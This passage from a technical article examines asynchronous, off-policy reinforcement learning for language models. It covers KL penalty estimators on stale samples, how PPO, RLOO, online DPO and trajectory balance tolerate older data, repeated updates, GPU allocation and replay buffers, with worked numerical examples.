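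Perplexity rose during training in the TL;DR runs, so the growth in KL divergence must have outweighed any loss of entropy. Using perplexity to compare KL divergence between a synchronous and an asynchronous run is riskier, because the difference in log-perplexity equals the difference in KL divergence only if both runs end with the same entropy. Equal entropy is plausible for two runs of the same method with the same final win rate, but Noukhovitch and colleagues don't report entropy.

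The PPO sweep is more exposed to this error because its runs ended at different stages of training. The runs with fresher samples had progressed further and had probably lost more entropy, so perplexity would understate their drift more. Plotting the runs against the true KL divergence would therefore stretch the upper end of their shared curve towards higher drift. The runs would still fall on one curve if entropy depended only on how far a run had progressed, but they would separate if older samples also changed how quickly the policy lost entropy.

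Estimating the KL divergence itself would take almost no extra compute, because a run with a KL penalty already computes the log-ratio between policy and reference for every response.

### A KL penalty averaged over stale samples

That estimate needs responses from the current policy, and an asynchronous trainer has responses from an older one. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies this as a general difficulty of off-policy learning. Averaging the same log-ratio over the behaviour policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives a different quantity:

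$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta].$$

Averaging the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference model over older samples gives the behaviour policy's KL drift minus the distance the policy has moved since. The faster the current policy moves away from its samples, the smaller its drift appears.

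Suppose the reference gives two responses probabilities of 0.5 each, the behaviour policy gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the current policy gives 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and the true divergence is

$$0.8 \times 0.47 - 0.2 \times 0.92 \approx 0.19.$$

Averaged over the behaviour policy's samples, it becomes

$$0.6 \times 0.47 - 0.4 \times 0.92 \approx -0.08.$$

This estimate is negative, which a KL divergence can't be. Multiplying each term by its importance weight, $0.8/0.6$ for the first response and $0.2/0.4$ for the second, gives the correct value of 0.19.

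The example exaggerates the problem for a short lag. In the steady-movement model from the start of this section, the unweighted average after $n$ updates with a lag of $s$ is about $c(n-s)^2 - cs^2 = c(n^2 - 2ns)$, while the true drift is $cn^2$, so the estimate is too low by a fraction $2s/n$. After 256 updates, that fraction is under 1% for a lag of one and 50% for a lag of 64. The error is proportionally larger early in a run, when the drift is still small.

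### From the estimate to the gradient

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimate is right. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two KL estimators, each used in two places. K1 is the plain log-ratio used above. K3 is $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. It has the same average as K1 over fresh samples but varies less and is never negative. A system can subtract either one from the reward, as PPO-based RLHF does with K1, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does with K3.

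The two-response example has one free parameter, the log-odds of the first response, so each gradient is easy to work out. A positive number in the table means that the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. The exact gradient is 0.22.

| Penalty | Fresh samples | Stale samples, no weights |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | −0.20 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | −0.18 |
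| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | 0.53 |

When K1 is in the loss, its gradient on fresh samples averages zero, so it only adds noise. On stale samples, it pushes the policy the wrong way. Only the last term in the equation for the stale average depends on the current weights, so the reference policy does not affect the gradient, and minimising the expression moves the current policy away from the behaviour policy.

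Shah and colleagues tested all four versions in asynchronous runs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, and a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems at a level of 10. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, the two versions whose gradients have the right sign in the table. It was unstable with the other two versions and without any penalty. K1 in the reward gave better final scores than K3 in the loss.

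So with stale data, the KL penalty can keep a run from failing as well as limit drift. Shah and colleagues add that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between runs with a penalty and runs without one. The tasks had checkable answers, so the results don't show how the choice of estimator affects overoptimisation of a learned reward.

### Correcting the penalty, and when to leave it alone

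*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps K3 in the loss and multiplies it by each token's importance weight. Because the gradient also passes through the weight, this corrects K3's bias as well as the bias from stale samples. In the two-response example, it gives exactly 0.22. The report says the uncorrected version can give huge weight to tokens that are now much less likely than under the reference, which destabilises training. It also says that maths can benefit from a weak penalty or none, so the best strength depends on the task.

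Another option is K2, half the square of the log-ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that using K2 in the loss gives an unbiased gradient on fresh samples and generally less bias on stale ones than K1 or K3. In the example, K2 in the loss gives the same gradient as K1 in the reward, which is 0.35 on stale samples.

Exact weighting of whole responses is impractical because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so its variance can grow exponentially with length. Suppose each token's squared weight averages 1.01, independently of the others. For 128-token responses, the average squared weight is 3.6, and a batch of 512 is worth about 143 fresh responses. For 1,000-token responses, the average is about 21,000, and the same batch is worth less than one fresh response. Most systems therefore weight each token separately. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*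 (2026) points out that this leaves the gradient biased, and that a few tokens with very large weights can still dominate it. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes a KL estimator that reduces variance by using the full next-token distribution at each position instead of only the sampled token. The estimator also has a version for samples from an older policy.

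There is also an argument for using no weights. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) considers a method that subtracts the K1 penalty from the reward and then subtracts the group's average from the result. At the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, every response has the same reward after the penalty, so all the advantages are zero and the policy does not change, regardless of which policy generated the samples.

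In the two-response example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the two responses earn rewards of 0.139 and 0. The best policy then gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. After the KL penalty, the first response is worth $0.139 - 0.1 \times 0.47 = 0.092$ and the second is worth $0 + 0.1 \times 0.92 = 0.092$. Because these values are equal, any mixture of the two responses gives an advantage of zero.

This guarantees only that the optimum is a stationary point. Away from it, the unweighted gradient differs from the true one. Cao and colleagues' proof that the method finds the optimum requires samples that cover everything the candidate policies might produce. The result also depends on weighting the reward and the penalty in the same way, whereas GRPO applies importance weights to the reward term but usually not to the penalty. At the optimum in the example, the reward term would be correct but the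 K3 penalty would be 2.4 times too strong, so the policy would move back towards the reference. Stale samples can therefore reduce KL drift as well as increase it, depending on how the software computes the penalty. The effect fades as the policy changes more slowly, because the behaviour policy and the current policy become nearly the same.

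## Which losses tolerate older samples, and why?

In the PPO sweep, older samples slowed training but didn't change the trade-off between win rate and drift. Noukhovitch and colleagues then repeated the test with other losses, and performance fell far more with some than with others as the samples aged.

### Four methods at increasing staleness

The experiment again used the 410-million-parameter model and the TL;DR task, with $N$, the number of mini-batches generated at a time, set to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. PPO, Proximal RLOO and online DPO used the same learning rate. The fourth method, *best-of-2*, samples two responses and fine-tunes the model to imitate the one with the higher reward.

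PPO did slightly better than online DPO and RLOO when the samples were fresh. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), which reused these runs as baselines, lists win rates of 86% for PPO, 85% for online DPO and 82% for RLOO.

As $N$ grew, PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance, while online DPO stayed close to its best. At $N = 4$, online DPO reached a higher win rate with less drift than the other methods. At $N = 64$, it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

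With fresh samples, the three methods ended with nearly the same perplexity under the reference model (1.13 or 1.14), so online DPO had moved the policy about as far as the others had. Its tolerance of older samples therefore probably isn't due to smaller policy changes, which would have kept those samples from going far out of date.

PPO's narrow lead on fresh samples doesn't hold on maths. On GSM8K, synchronous online DPO solved 52.2% of test problems, compared with 50.0% for synchronous RLOO and 50.3% for a well-tuned PPO baseline from earlier work. Online DPO drifted slightly further than RLOO, with a perplexity of 1.092 compared to 1.078.

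### Two responses and a contrast between them

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether Online DPO tolerates older samples because it uses two responses per prompt. Best-of-2 also uses two, but its performance fell as the samples aged. They concluded that Online DPO's robustness may come from its contrastive loss, which lowers the probability of the worse response as well as raising that of the better one.

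RLOO complicates this explanation. The main text says that it sampled one response per prompt, but its formula needs at least two, and the appendix lists two. Suppose the better response $y_+$ scores $\Delta$ more than the worse one $y_-$, and their importance weights are $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$. Before clipping, the RLOO update is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\,\big[\rho_+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_+|x) - \rho_-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_-|x)\big].$$

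The online DPO update is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_+|x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_-|x)\big],$$

where the margin $h$ measures how much the log-odds of the better response over the worse one have grown relative to the reference:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}.$$

When both importance weights are 1, the two updates point in the same direction. RLOO is therefore also contrastive, yet it lost much of its performance, so a contrast between two responses can't fully explain why some losses tolerate older samples.

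The remaining differences are in step size. RLOO's step grows with the reward gap, whereas DPO's doesn't depend on the gap and shrinks as the margin grows. Clipping also removes a response from RLOO's update once the response's probability has changed too much since generation. None of the experiments separates these effects.

### The same old samples under each loss

The two-response example used earlier for the KL penalty shows how the losses differ. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, the behaviour policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the current policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. In this version, the first response earns a reward of 1, the second earns 0, and there is no separate KL penalty. The table shows each loss's average push on the log-odds of the first response.

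| Loss | Fresh samples | Stale samples |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, no importance weight | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| RLOO, importance weight | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Proximal RLOO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.16 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Online DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.015 | 0.022 |

A policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy. If the samples come from an older policy, responses are counted as often as the older policy chose them, unless the loss reweights them. Suppose there are two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the older policy chose the first 60% of the time. If the loss subtracts the mean reward but doesn't reweight the samples, the gradient with respect to the difference between the two responses' logits is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, however far the current policy has moved. If the current policy already chose the first response 99% of the time, the correct gradient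 would be about 0.01, so the stale one would be about 24 times too large.

The importance weight corrects the average gradient but adds noise. Clipping then removes the gradient from both responses, because the first is now 1.33 times as likely as when it was sampled and the second is half as likely, which puts both outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2. The policy learns nothing more until new responses arrive.

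Best-of-2 trains the policy to imitate the better of two responses from the behaviour policy. That is the first one 84% of the time, so training moves the policy towards producing it 84% of the time. A policy that already produced it more often would move back. With a large $N$, the policy makes many updates towards the same outdated target, which may be why best-of-2 did badly, although Noukhovitch and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

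The online DPO figures are smaller because of the factor $\beta$, so only the ratio between them is informative. Stale samples make the push 1.5 times too strong, as for RLOO without weights, because pairs of different responses come up 48% of the time under the behaviour policy but 32% under the current one, and DPO doesn't correct for the difference. Its robustness must come from something the example leaves out, or from how its push changes over many updates.

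Without importance weights, the baseline also affects the result. With fresh samples, subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. With the stale samples here, the push becomes $0.12 + 0.20b$. It is correct at $b = 0.2$, well below the behaviour policy's average reward of 0.6. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly treat the baseline as a setting to tune when the samples are off-policy. (REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method on which RLOO builds.)

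### Where the old probability goes

Not everyone agreed that RLOO needed a correction for old samples. The developers of Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), a method from 2024, argued that the RLOO update was already suitable for off-policy data. As Noukhovitch and colleagues write it, CoPG divides by the old probability inside the logarithm. For one response with advantage $A$, it maximises

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\,A = A\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - A\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x).$$

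The last term doesn't depend on the current weights $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. The update is therefore $A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, the same as in ordinary RLOO, and the behaviour policy no longer appears in it.

Proximal RLOO uses the ratio itself, without the logarithm. Its gradient before clipping is

$$\nabla\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\,A\right] = \frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\,A = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x).$$

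The final step uses $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Here the ratio survives as an importance weight, which multiplies the update.

Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the CoPG version's win rate fell to zero at $N = 16$, while Proximal RLOO remained effective. Plain RLOO can therefore fail badly on old samples. The comparison doesn't establish that the missing importance weight caused the failure, because Proximal RLOO adds both the weight and clipping.

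Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that clipping matters more than importance sampling in GRPO and similar methods, because it limits the size of policy updates. They find that the clipping range can often be much wider than usual, which speeds up learning without making it unstable.

Their argument also explains how an update that ignores the behaviour policy can still make sense. Consider the policy $\pi$ that maximises reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$. For any two responses to the same prompt, it satisfies

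$$r_1 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_t(y_1|x)} = r_2 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_t(y_2|x)}.$$

This equation holds for the two responses regardless of which policy generated them. A training loss can therefore square the difference between the two sides and sum over all pairs in a group. Before the first update on this loss, $\pi = \pi_t$ and both logarithms are zero. Yao and colleagues show, without assuming which policy generated the responses, that the loss's gradient at that point is a constant multiple of the unweighted update with a group-average baseline.

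But a single step on this loss doesn't necessarily improve the policy. Yao and colleagues point out that without some limit on the updates, unweighted REINFORCE can settle on the wrong response, and they use an example with three possible responses to show it. Suppose that the responses earn 1, 0.8 and 0, and that the behaviour policy gives them probabilities of 5%, 75% and 20%. The average reward is 0.65. If the policy has one adjustable score (logit) per response, the pushes on the scores are

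$$0.05 \times 0.35 = 0.0175, \qquad 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125, \qquad 0.20 \times (-0.65) = -0.13.$$

The second response's score rises more than six times as fast as the best response's because it appears so often in the samples. If training continued indefinitely on this fixed distribution, the policy would end up always giving the second response. Fresh samples would correct this because, as the second response became more common, the average reward would approach 0.8 and only the best response would still have a clear advantage.

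An asynchronous run keeps replacing its behaviour policy, so it falls between these cases. At low staleness, new samples arrive before the error has grown much. At $N = 16$, the run makes 16 updates in a row on samples from the same old weights.

### What is proved about DPO, and what isn't

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says an advantage of DPO is that it doesn't depend on how the samples were generated. If one summary is better than another, it remains better whichever version of the model wrote it.

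Under some conditions, DPO provably has the same optimum whichever policy generated the samples. Suppose a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, as the reward model's training loss also assumes. The expected DPO loss for that pair is then smallest when $\beta h = r_1 - r_2$. The behaviour policy affects how often each pair appears but not where that pair's loss is smallest. If the pairs cover all possible responses and the trained policy is flexible enough to reach every minimum at once, minimising the DPO loss gives the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward.

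Online DPO, as Noukhovitch and colleagues use it, doesn't meet these conditions. Their reward model always labels the higher-scoring response as better, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If labels were instead sampled according to the reward gap, a gap of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$ would put the minimum at a margin of 10. With fixed labels, the gradient with respect to the margin is still 54% of its initial size at that point. The run also stops after 256 updates, long before it could reach such a minimum. Lanchantin and colleagues note that a fall in the DPO loss doesn't guarantee any particular increase in expected reward.

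Old pairs can also underrepresent responses that the current policy favours. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the behaviour policy gave the third a probability of 5%, while the current policy gives it 80%. Only 9.5% of the old pairs compare the third response with a different one, whereas 32% of fresh pairs would. If the third response is bad, the old samples provide few chances to correct it, even though every pair is labelled correctly.

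The shrinking step size could explain why online DPO nevertheless did so well. The margin measures movement from the reference policy, while clipping depends on movement from the behaviour policy. When 64 updates in a row use samples from the same weights, clipping may remove much of the signal early in the round, whereas DPO keeps learning from those samples in gradually smaller steps. Testing this conjecture would require, for example, running RLOO with DPO's step sizes or online DPO with clipping.

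### Larger policies and larger reward models

Online DPO also tolerated older samples better as the policy grew. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained policies of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters against the same 410-million-parameter reward model, with $N$ from 1 to 64. The smallest policy's results were spread out, and those at $N = 16$ and $N = 32$ were far from its best. The largest policy's worst result, at $N = 64$, was fairly close to its best.

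The paper doesn't explain why larger models tolerate older samples better. One possibility is that each update changes a larger model's behaviour less, so after 64 updates it is still closer to the policy that generated the samples. Another is that the larger policy was approaching the highest win rate it could reach, which would leave less room for differences between runs. The experiment used only online DPO, so it doesn't show whether PPO and RLOO also tolerate older samples better with larger models.

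A larger reward model didn't have the same effect. With a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters allowed the policy to reach the same win rate with less drift, in line with earlier work on overoptimisation. Drift became more similar across runs at different $N$, but win rates did not. At $N = 64$, the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate. A better reward model scores old responses more accurately, but the policy still trains on responses generated by an earlier version of itself.

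### DPO with less frequent synchronisation

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DPO on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The generator received new weights every $s$ updates, with $s$ = 1, 5, 10 or 100. This matches Noukhovitch and colleagues' setup with $N = s$, so samples at $s = 100$ are 49.5 updates old on average. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran offline DPO, in which the starting model generates all the responses, and GRPO with fresh samples.

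One set of runs used competition maths problems, and a program checked the answers. The other used 1,000 real requests to a chatbot, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. The table gives accuracy on three maths benchmarks and GPT-4o's judgements on two chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval score corrects for response length. A dash marks an unreported setting.

| Method | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
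|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On maths, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, and both were clearly better than offline DPO. The online runs differed by no more than the margin of error, which is about 5 points on AMC23.

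The chat results are less uniform. AlpacaEval scores changed little between $s = 1$ and $s = 10$, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 50.4 to 43.0, with a margin of about 2 points on each. The drop nearly disappeared when an older GPT-4 model judged the same benchmark, with scores of 60.1 and 59.4. At $s = 100$, training with the settings chosen for the chat task was too unstable to use. Over 100 updates at this batch size, the generator would have answered each of the 1,000 prompts about three times before receiving new weights.

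The maths and chat runs also treated the reference policy differently, so the difference in their results is hard to attribute to the task. In the chat runs, the reference stayed fixed, with a weak $\beta$ of 0.01. In the online maths runs, $\beta$ was 0.1, and the reference changed whenever the generator did. The reference and the behaviour policy were then the same model, so the DPO margin measured how far the policy had moved since it generated the samples. As that distance grew, the loss gave the pair less weight, somewhat like gradual clipping. At $s = 1$, the margin was always zero, so every pair had the same weight.

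In the maths runs, keeping the reference model fixed made it more likely that responses would become very short and reward would fall. Updating it helped prevent this, but the loss then no longer tied the policy to its starting point. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report KL drift, so the maths runs could have matched in accuracy while drifting by different amounts. They do report that the policy's entropy fell substantially in the online maths runs and less in the chat runs.

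For the chat task, they also selected the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward on separate prompts. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it can hide a late decline that comparing final checkpoints would reveal.

Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on fresh samples, so their study doesn't show that DPO tolerates old samples better than GRPO. They left off-policy GRPO to future work because GRPO has no proof like the one for PPO's token-by-token weighting, which relies on an advantage estimated for each step.

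Lu and colleagues tested GRPO off-policy by training Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with the maximum staleness set to 2 or 8. They compared it with several losses designed for off-policy data, and all of them, including GRPO, reached about the same accuracy as synchronous training. The asynchronous runs did slightly better on MATH500 and OlympiadBench and slightly worse on Minerva Math. GRPO's usual importance weights and clipping were enough at these levels of staleness, without further correction.

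This result limits how far the early comparison generalises. In that comparison, which used a 410-million-parameter model and a learned reward, PPO and RLOO did much worse than online DPO on old samples. With a model about 20 times larger and a reward that a program could check, the choice of loss hardly mattered at a staleness of up to 8. The two studies differ in model size, reward and training settings, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

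### Trajectory balance

Bartoldson and colleagues took a different approach and used a loss that is meant for off-policy data from the start. *Trajectory balance* comes from research on models that sample in proportion to a reward. For each response, define the reward after the KL penalty as

$$a_i = r(x,y_i) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)}.$$

As in Cao and colleagues' argument for leaving out importance weights, the best policy makes $a_i$ equal for all responses to a prompt, whichever policy wrote them. The loss measures how far a group of $K$ responses is from satisfying this condition:

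$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta^2 K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(a_i - \bar a)^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the group average.

Up to a constant, the resulting update is the one Cao and colleagues analysed, unweighted RLOO with $a_i$ in place of the raw reward. Because $a_i$ changes as the policy changes, the stale push in the two-response example with $\beta = 0.5$ falls from 0.24 to 0.07, and it reaches zero when the first response has a probability of 88%. With the raw reward, it would stay at 0.24.

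For the TL;DR experiments, three GPUs generated responses and one trained the model. Every 10 updates, the generators received new weights and their new responses were added to a *replay buffer*, a store from which the trainer can draw the same sample more than once. Half of the draws came from the latest additions, which were at most 19 updates old. The other half could come from any point in the run and favoured responses with high rewards. The trainer used 20 responses per prompt because the loss gives a noisy gradient with only a few.

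With 625 updates and two generators, the 410-million-parameter model reached a win rate of 86% at a perplexity of 1.13, compared with 85% at 1.13 for synchronous online DPO and 86% at 1.14 for synchronous PPO. At this precision, the result is closer to a tie with PPO and online DPO, although Bartoldson and colleagues describe it as beating all the on-policy baselines on the combination of win rate and drift. Matching them with samples this old is still impressive.

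Trajectory balance also has a better plotted frontier of win rate against perplexity than online DPO, but the two curves come from different kinds of experiments. The online DPO points come from runs with increasingly old samples, while the trajectory balance points come from varying the number of updates, the number of generators and the schedule for $\beta$, which started at 1 and fell to 0.05. Changing the number of updates or the KL penalty moves a policy along its frontier, so the plot partly compares a tuned method with one that used a single set of training settings.

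The reported roughly fivefold speed-up over asynchronous online DPO also has several causes. Each update used 160 responses instead of 512, so the standard run of 256 updates trained on 40,960 samples instead of 131,072. At 2.8 billion parameters, the speed-up was 3.8-fold. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the lower figure to gradient checkpointing and note that they hadn't used some of the optimisations in the baseline.

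Even this loss depended on recent samples. The win rate was 80% when 60% of draws came from the latest additions, 82% when half did, and 67% when 40% did. Half of the training data could be much older without obvious harm, but raising that share to 60% lowered the win rate by 15 points.

The GSM8K runs needed even fresher data. The generators received new weights every two updates, and 95% of draws came from the latest additions, so most samples were at most three updates old. With these settings, the model solved an average of 54.6% of the test problems over three runs, compared with 52.6% for asynchronous online DPO. Synchronising less often or using a larger share of older samples lowered accuracy. One value of $\beta$ worked when the weights were synchronised every two updates, but training became unstable when they were synchronised every four.

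## What can idle training GPUs do when generation is the bottleneck?

Noukhovitch and colleagues tried using the training GPUs' idle time to train on the same batch again, a long-standing practice in PPO called "PPO epochs".

### Two or three updates on each mini-batch

In the asynchronous TL;DR setup, Noukhovitch and colleagues generated one mini-batch at a time and made $T$ = 1, 2 or 3 updates on it. Over 131,072 samples, $T = 3$ gives 768 updates, compared with 256 for $T = 1$.

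With the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, more updates gave a higher win rate for the same number of generated samples. The paper reports no such gain at 2.8 billion. At every size, though, the runs with more updates drifted further for the same win rate, whereas one step of lag had not worsened the tradeoff between win rate and drift.

Extra updates probably also reduce variety, which perplexity can miss, so the true gap in KL divergence may be larger than the measured one.

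Repeated updates also make the samples older. In the one-step schedule, the generator's weights are one round behind, and each round contains $T$ updates, so at $T = 3$ staleness ranges from 3 to 5 updates. But online DPO stayed close to its best at $N = 8$, where staleness averages 3.5 and reaches 7, so staleness alone probably doesn't explain the extra drift.

The number of updates might explain this result, because a run that makes three times as many updates drifts further and may pass the point where more drift still raises win rate. A run with 768 fresh mini-batches would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of longer training, but Noukhovitch and colleagues don't report one.

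### Why repetition widens the margin

In online DPO, the weight on a pair's gradient, $\sigma(-\beta h)$, shrinks as the margin $h$ grows but never reaches zero, so every further update on the pair widens the margin.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.50 at a margin of 0 and still 0.27 at a margin of 10, where the odds of the better response are about 22,000 times their value under the reference. Two or three updates barely reduce the weight, so if the first update on a new pair widens the margin by 1, the second adds 0.95 and the third 0.90. After three updates the odds have grown 17-fold, compared with 2.7-fold after one.

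The weight stays positive because the loss treats each label as certain. If the loss instead used the probability $p$ that the higher-scoring response is better, the weight would be $p - \sigma(\beta h)$, which falls to zero and then becomes negative as $h$ grows. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to $p = 0.73$.

| Margin $h$ | Weight, label certain | Weight, label 73% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
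| 10 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| 30 | 0.05 | −0.22 |

The problem is worst for pairs with nearly equal rewards. With a reward gap of 0.1, the higher-scoring summary has a 52.5% chance of being better, and the ideal margin is only 1. In the example, the first update reaches that margin, and the other two carry the policy almost three times as far.

This explains why repetition adds drift, but not why that drift brings less improvement than it would on fresh pairs. Random variation between batches is a likely reason. Suppose each update moves the weights by a useful step $s$, the same for every batch, plus a random step of typical size $n$ that depends on the batch. Over three fresh batches, the useful steps add up to $3s$ and the random ones partly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{3}\,n$. Three updates on one batch also give $3s$, but they repeat the same random step, which adds up to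 $3n$. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so for the same progress the random part contributes $9n^2$ to the drift instead of $3n^2$.

In this simplified picture, three updates on a batch do roughly what one update with three times the learning rate would do. A higher learning rate might therefore give the same gain, which is worth checking before reusing samples. Noukhovitch and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

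### How many updates fit into the wait

Suppose generating a batch takes 40 seconds, and scoring it and training on it takes 15. With one update per batch, the training GPUs are idle for 25 seconds of every 40-second step. A second update fits in that idle time. A third would bring the training phase to 45 seconds and lengthen the step by 5 seconds.

That count is slightly pessimistic, because the reward model needs to score a batch only once and the trainer can store the reference policy's probabilities. This one-off work was 40% of the phase in the earlier estimate. Here it would take 6 seconds, leaving 9 seconds for each update, so three updates would take 33 seconds and a fourth would not fit.

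A 256-step run takes 171 minutes whether it makes one update per batch or three. The extra updates add drift but no time or GPU-hours. A team can use them to reach a higher win rate, as with the two smaller models, or to stop sooner. If two updates per batch reached the target after 200 steps, the run would finish 37 minutes earlier.

### Moving GPUs instead

The same wait means that training has more GPUs than it needs. Suppose the example uses eight GPUs, four for generation and four for training, and that both workloads can be split perfectly across GPUs.

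| Choice | GPUs generating / training | Step time | GPU-seconds per step | Updates per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the trainers idle | 4 / 4 | 40 s | 320 | 1 fresh |
| Train twice on each batch | 4 / 4 | 40 s | 320 | 1 fresh, 1 repeated |
| Move two GPUs to generation | 6 / 2 | 30 s | 240 | 1 fresh |
| Give up two training GPUs | 4 / 2 | 40 s | 240 | 1 fresh |

Moving two training GPUs to generation cuts the time per update by a quarter, and removing them instead cuts the cost by a quarter. Both options use each sample only once. In two minutes, the run with six generation GPUs makes four fresh updates, while the run that reuses its batches makes three fresh updates and three repeated ones. Reuse therefore speeds up learning only if the three repeated updates together improve the model more than one fresh update would, and it also increases drift.

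Moving GPUs isn't always possible, as the Olmo 3 run showed, and the best split between training and generation can change during a run. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to change the split. Restarting the software took 228 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs and 369 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model on 128. Their system keeps both the generation and training software ready on every GPU and stores the inactive software's data in CPU memory. On 32 GPUs, it moved eight from training to generation in 5.7 seconds and moved them back in 9.2 seconds.

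Another option is to split the generated data into smaller mini-batches, which gives more updates without repeating any sample. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) generated eight answers to each problem in a maths dataset and then trained on the whole set once. With 32 problems per update, the model made 1,259 updates and averaged 44.2% on five benchmarks. With 256 problems per update, it made 157 updates and averaged 41.9%. The smaller mini-batches did better even though most of their updates used much older samples. However, smaller mini-batches don't give idle GPUs much more to do, since the number of trained tokens stays the same. The extra updates may also move the policy further from its start again, and the experiments had no KL penalty.

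### Replay buffers

Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated their updates back to back. A replay buffer can instead spread the reuse over time by mixing earlier responses into later batches. This is standard in reinforcement learning on games, but most work on language models still discards responses after a few updates, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, treat the amount of reuse as a question of price. In their asynchronous design, the generators keep adding responses to a buffer that drops the oldest, and the trainer draws from it at random without removing anything. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a technical summary of the paper, sets out the cost model. If generating a response costs $\mu$ times as much compute as training on it, and the trainer uses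 each response $y$ times on average, each use costs $1 + \mu/y$ units instead of $1 + \mu$. Against this, reused samples are older and less varied, which makes the gradient noisier. The best amount of reuse is

$$y^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho + 1/x}},$$

where $x$ is the number of updates for which a response stays in the buffer and $\rho$ measures how strongly the samples in it are correlated. In the eight-GPU example, generation takes 160 GPU-seconds and training 60, so $\mu$ is about 2.7. With $x = 10$, the formula gives 2.1 uses per response if $\rho = 0.5$ and 3.7 if $\rho = 0.1$. Because of the square root, generation has to become four times as expensive to justify twice as much reuse.

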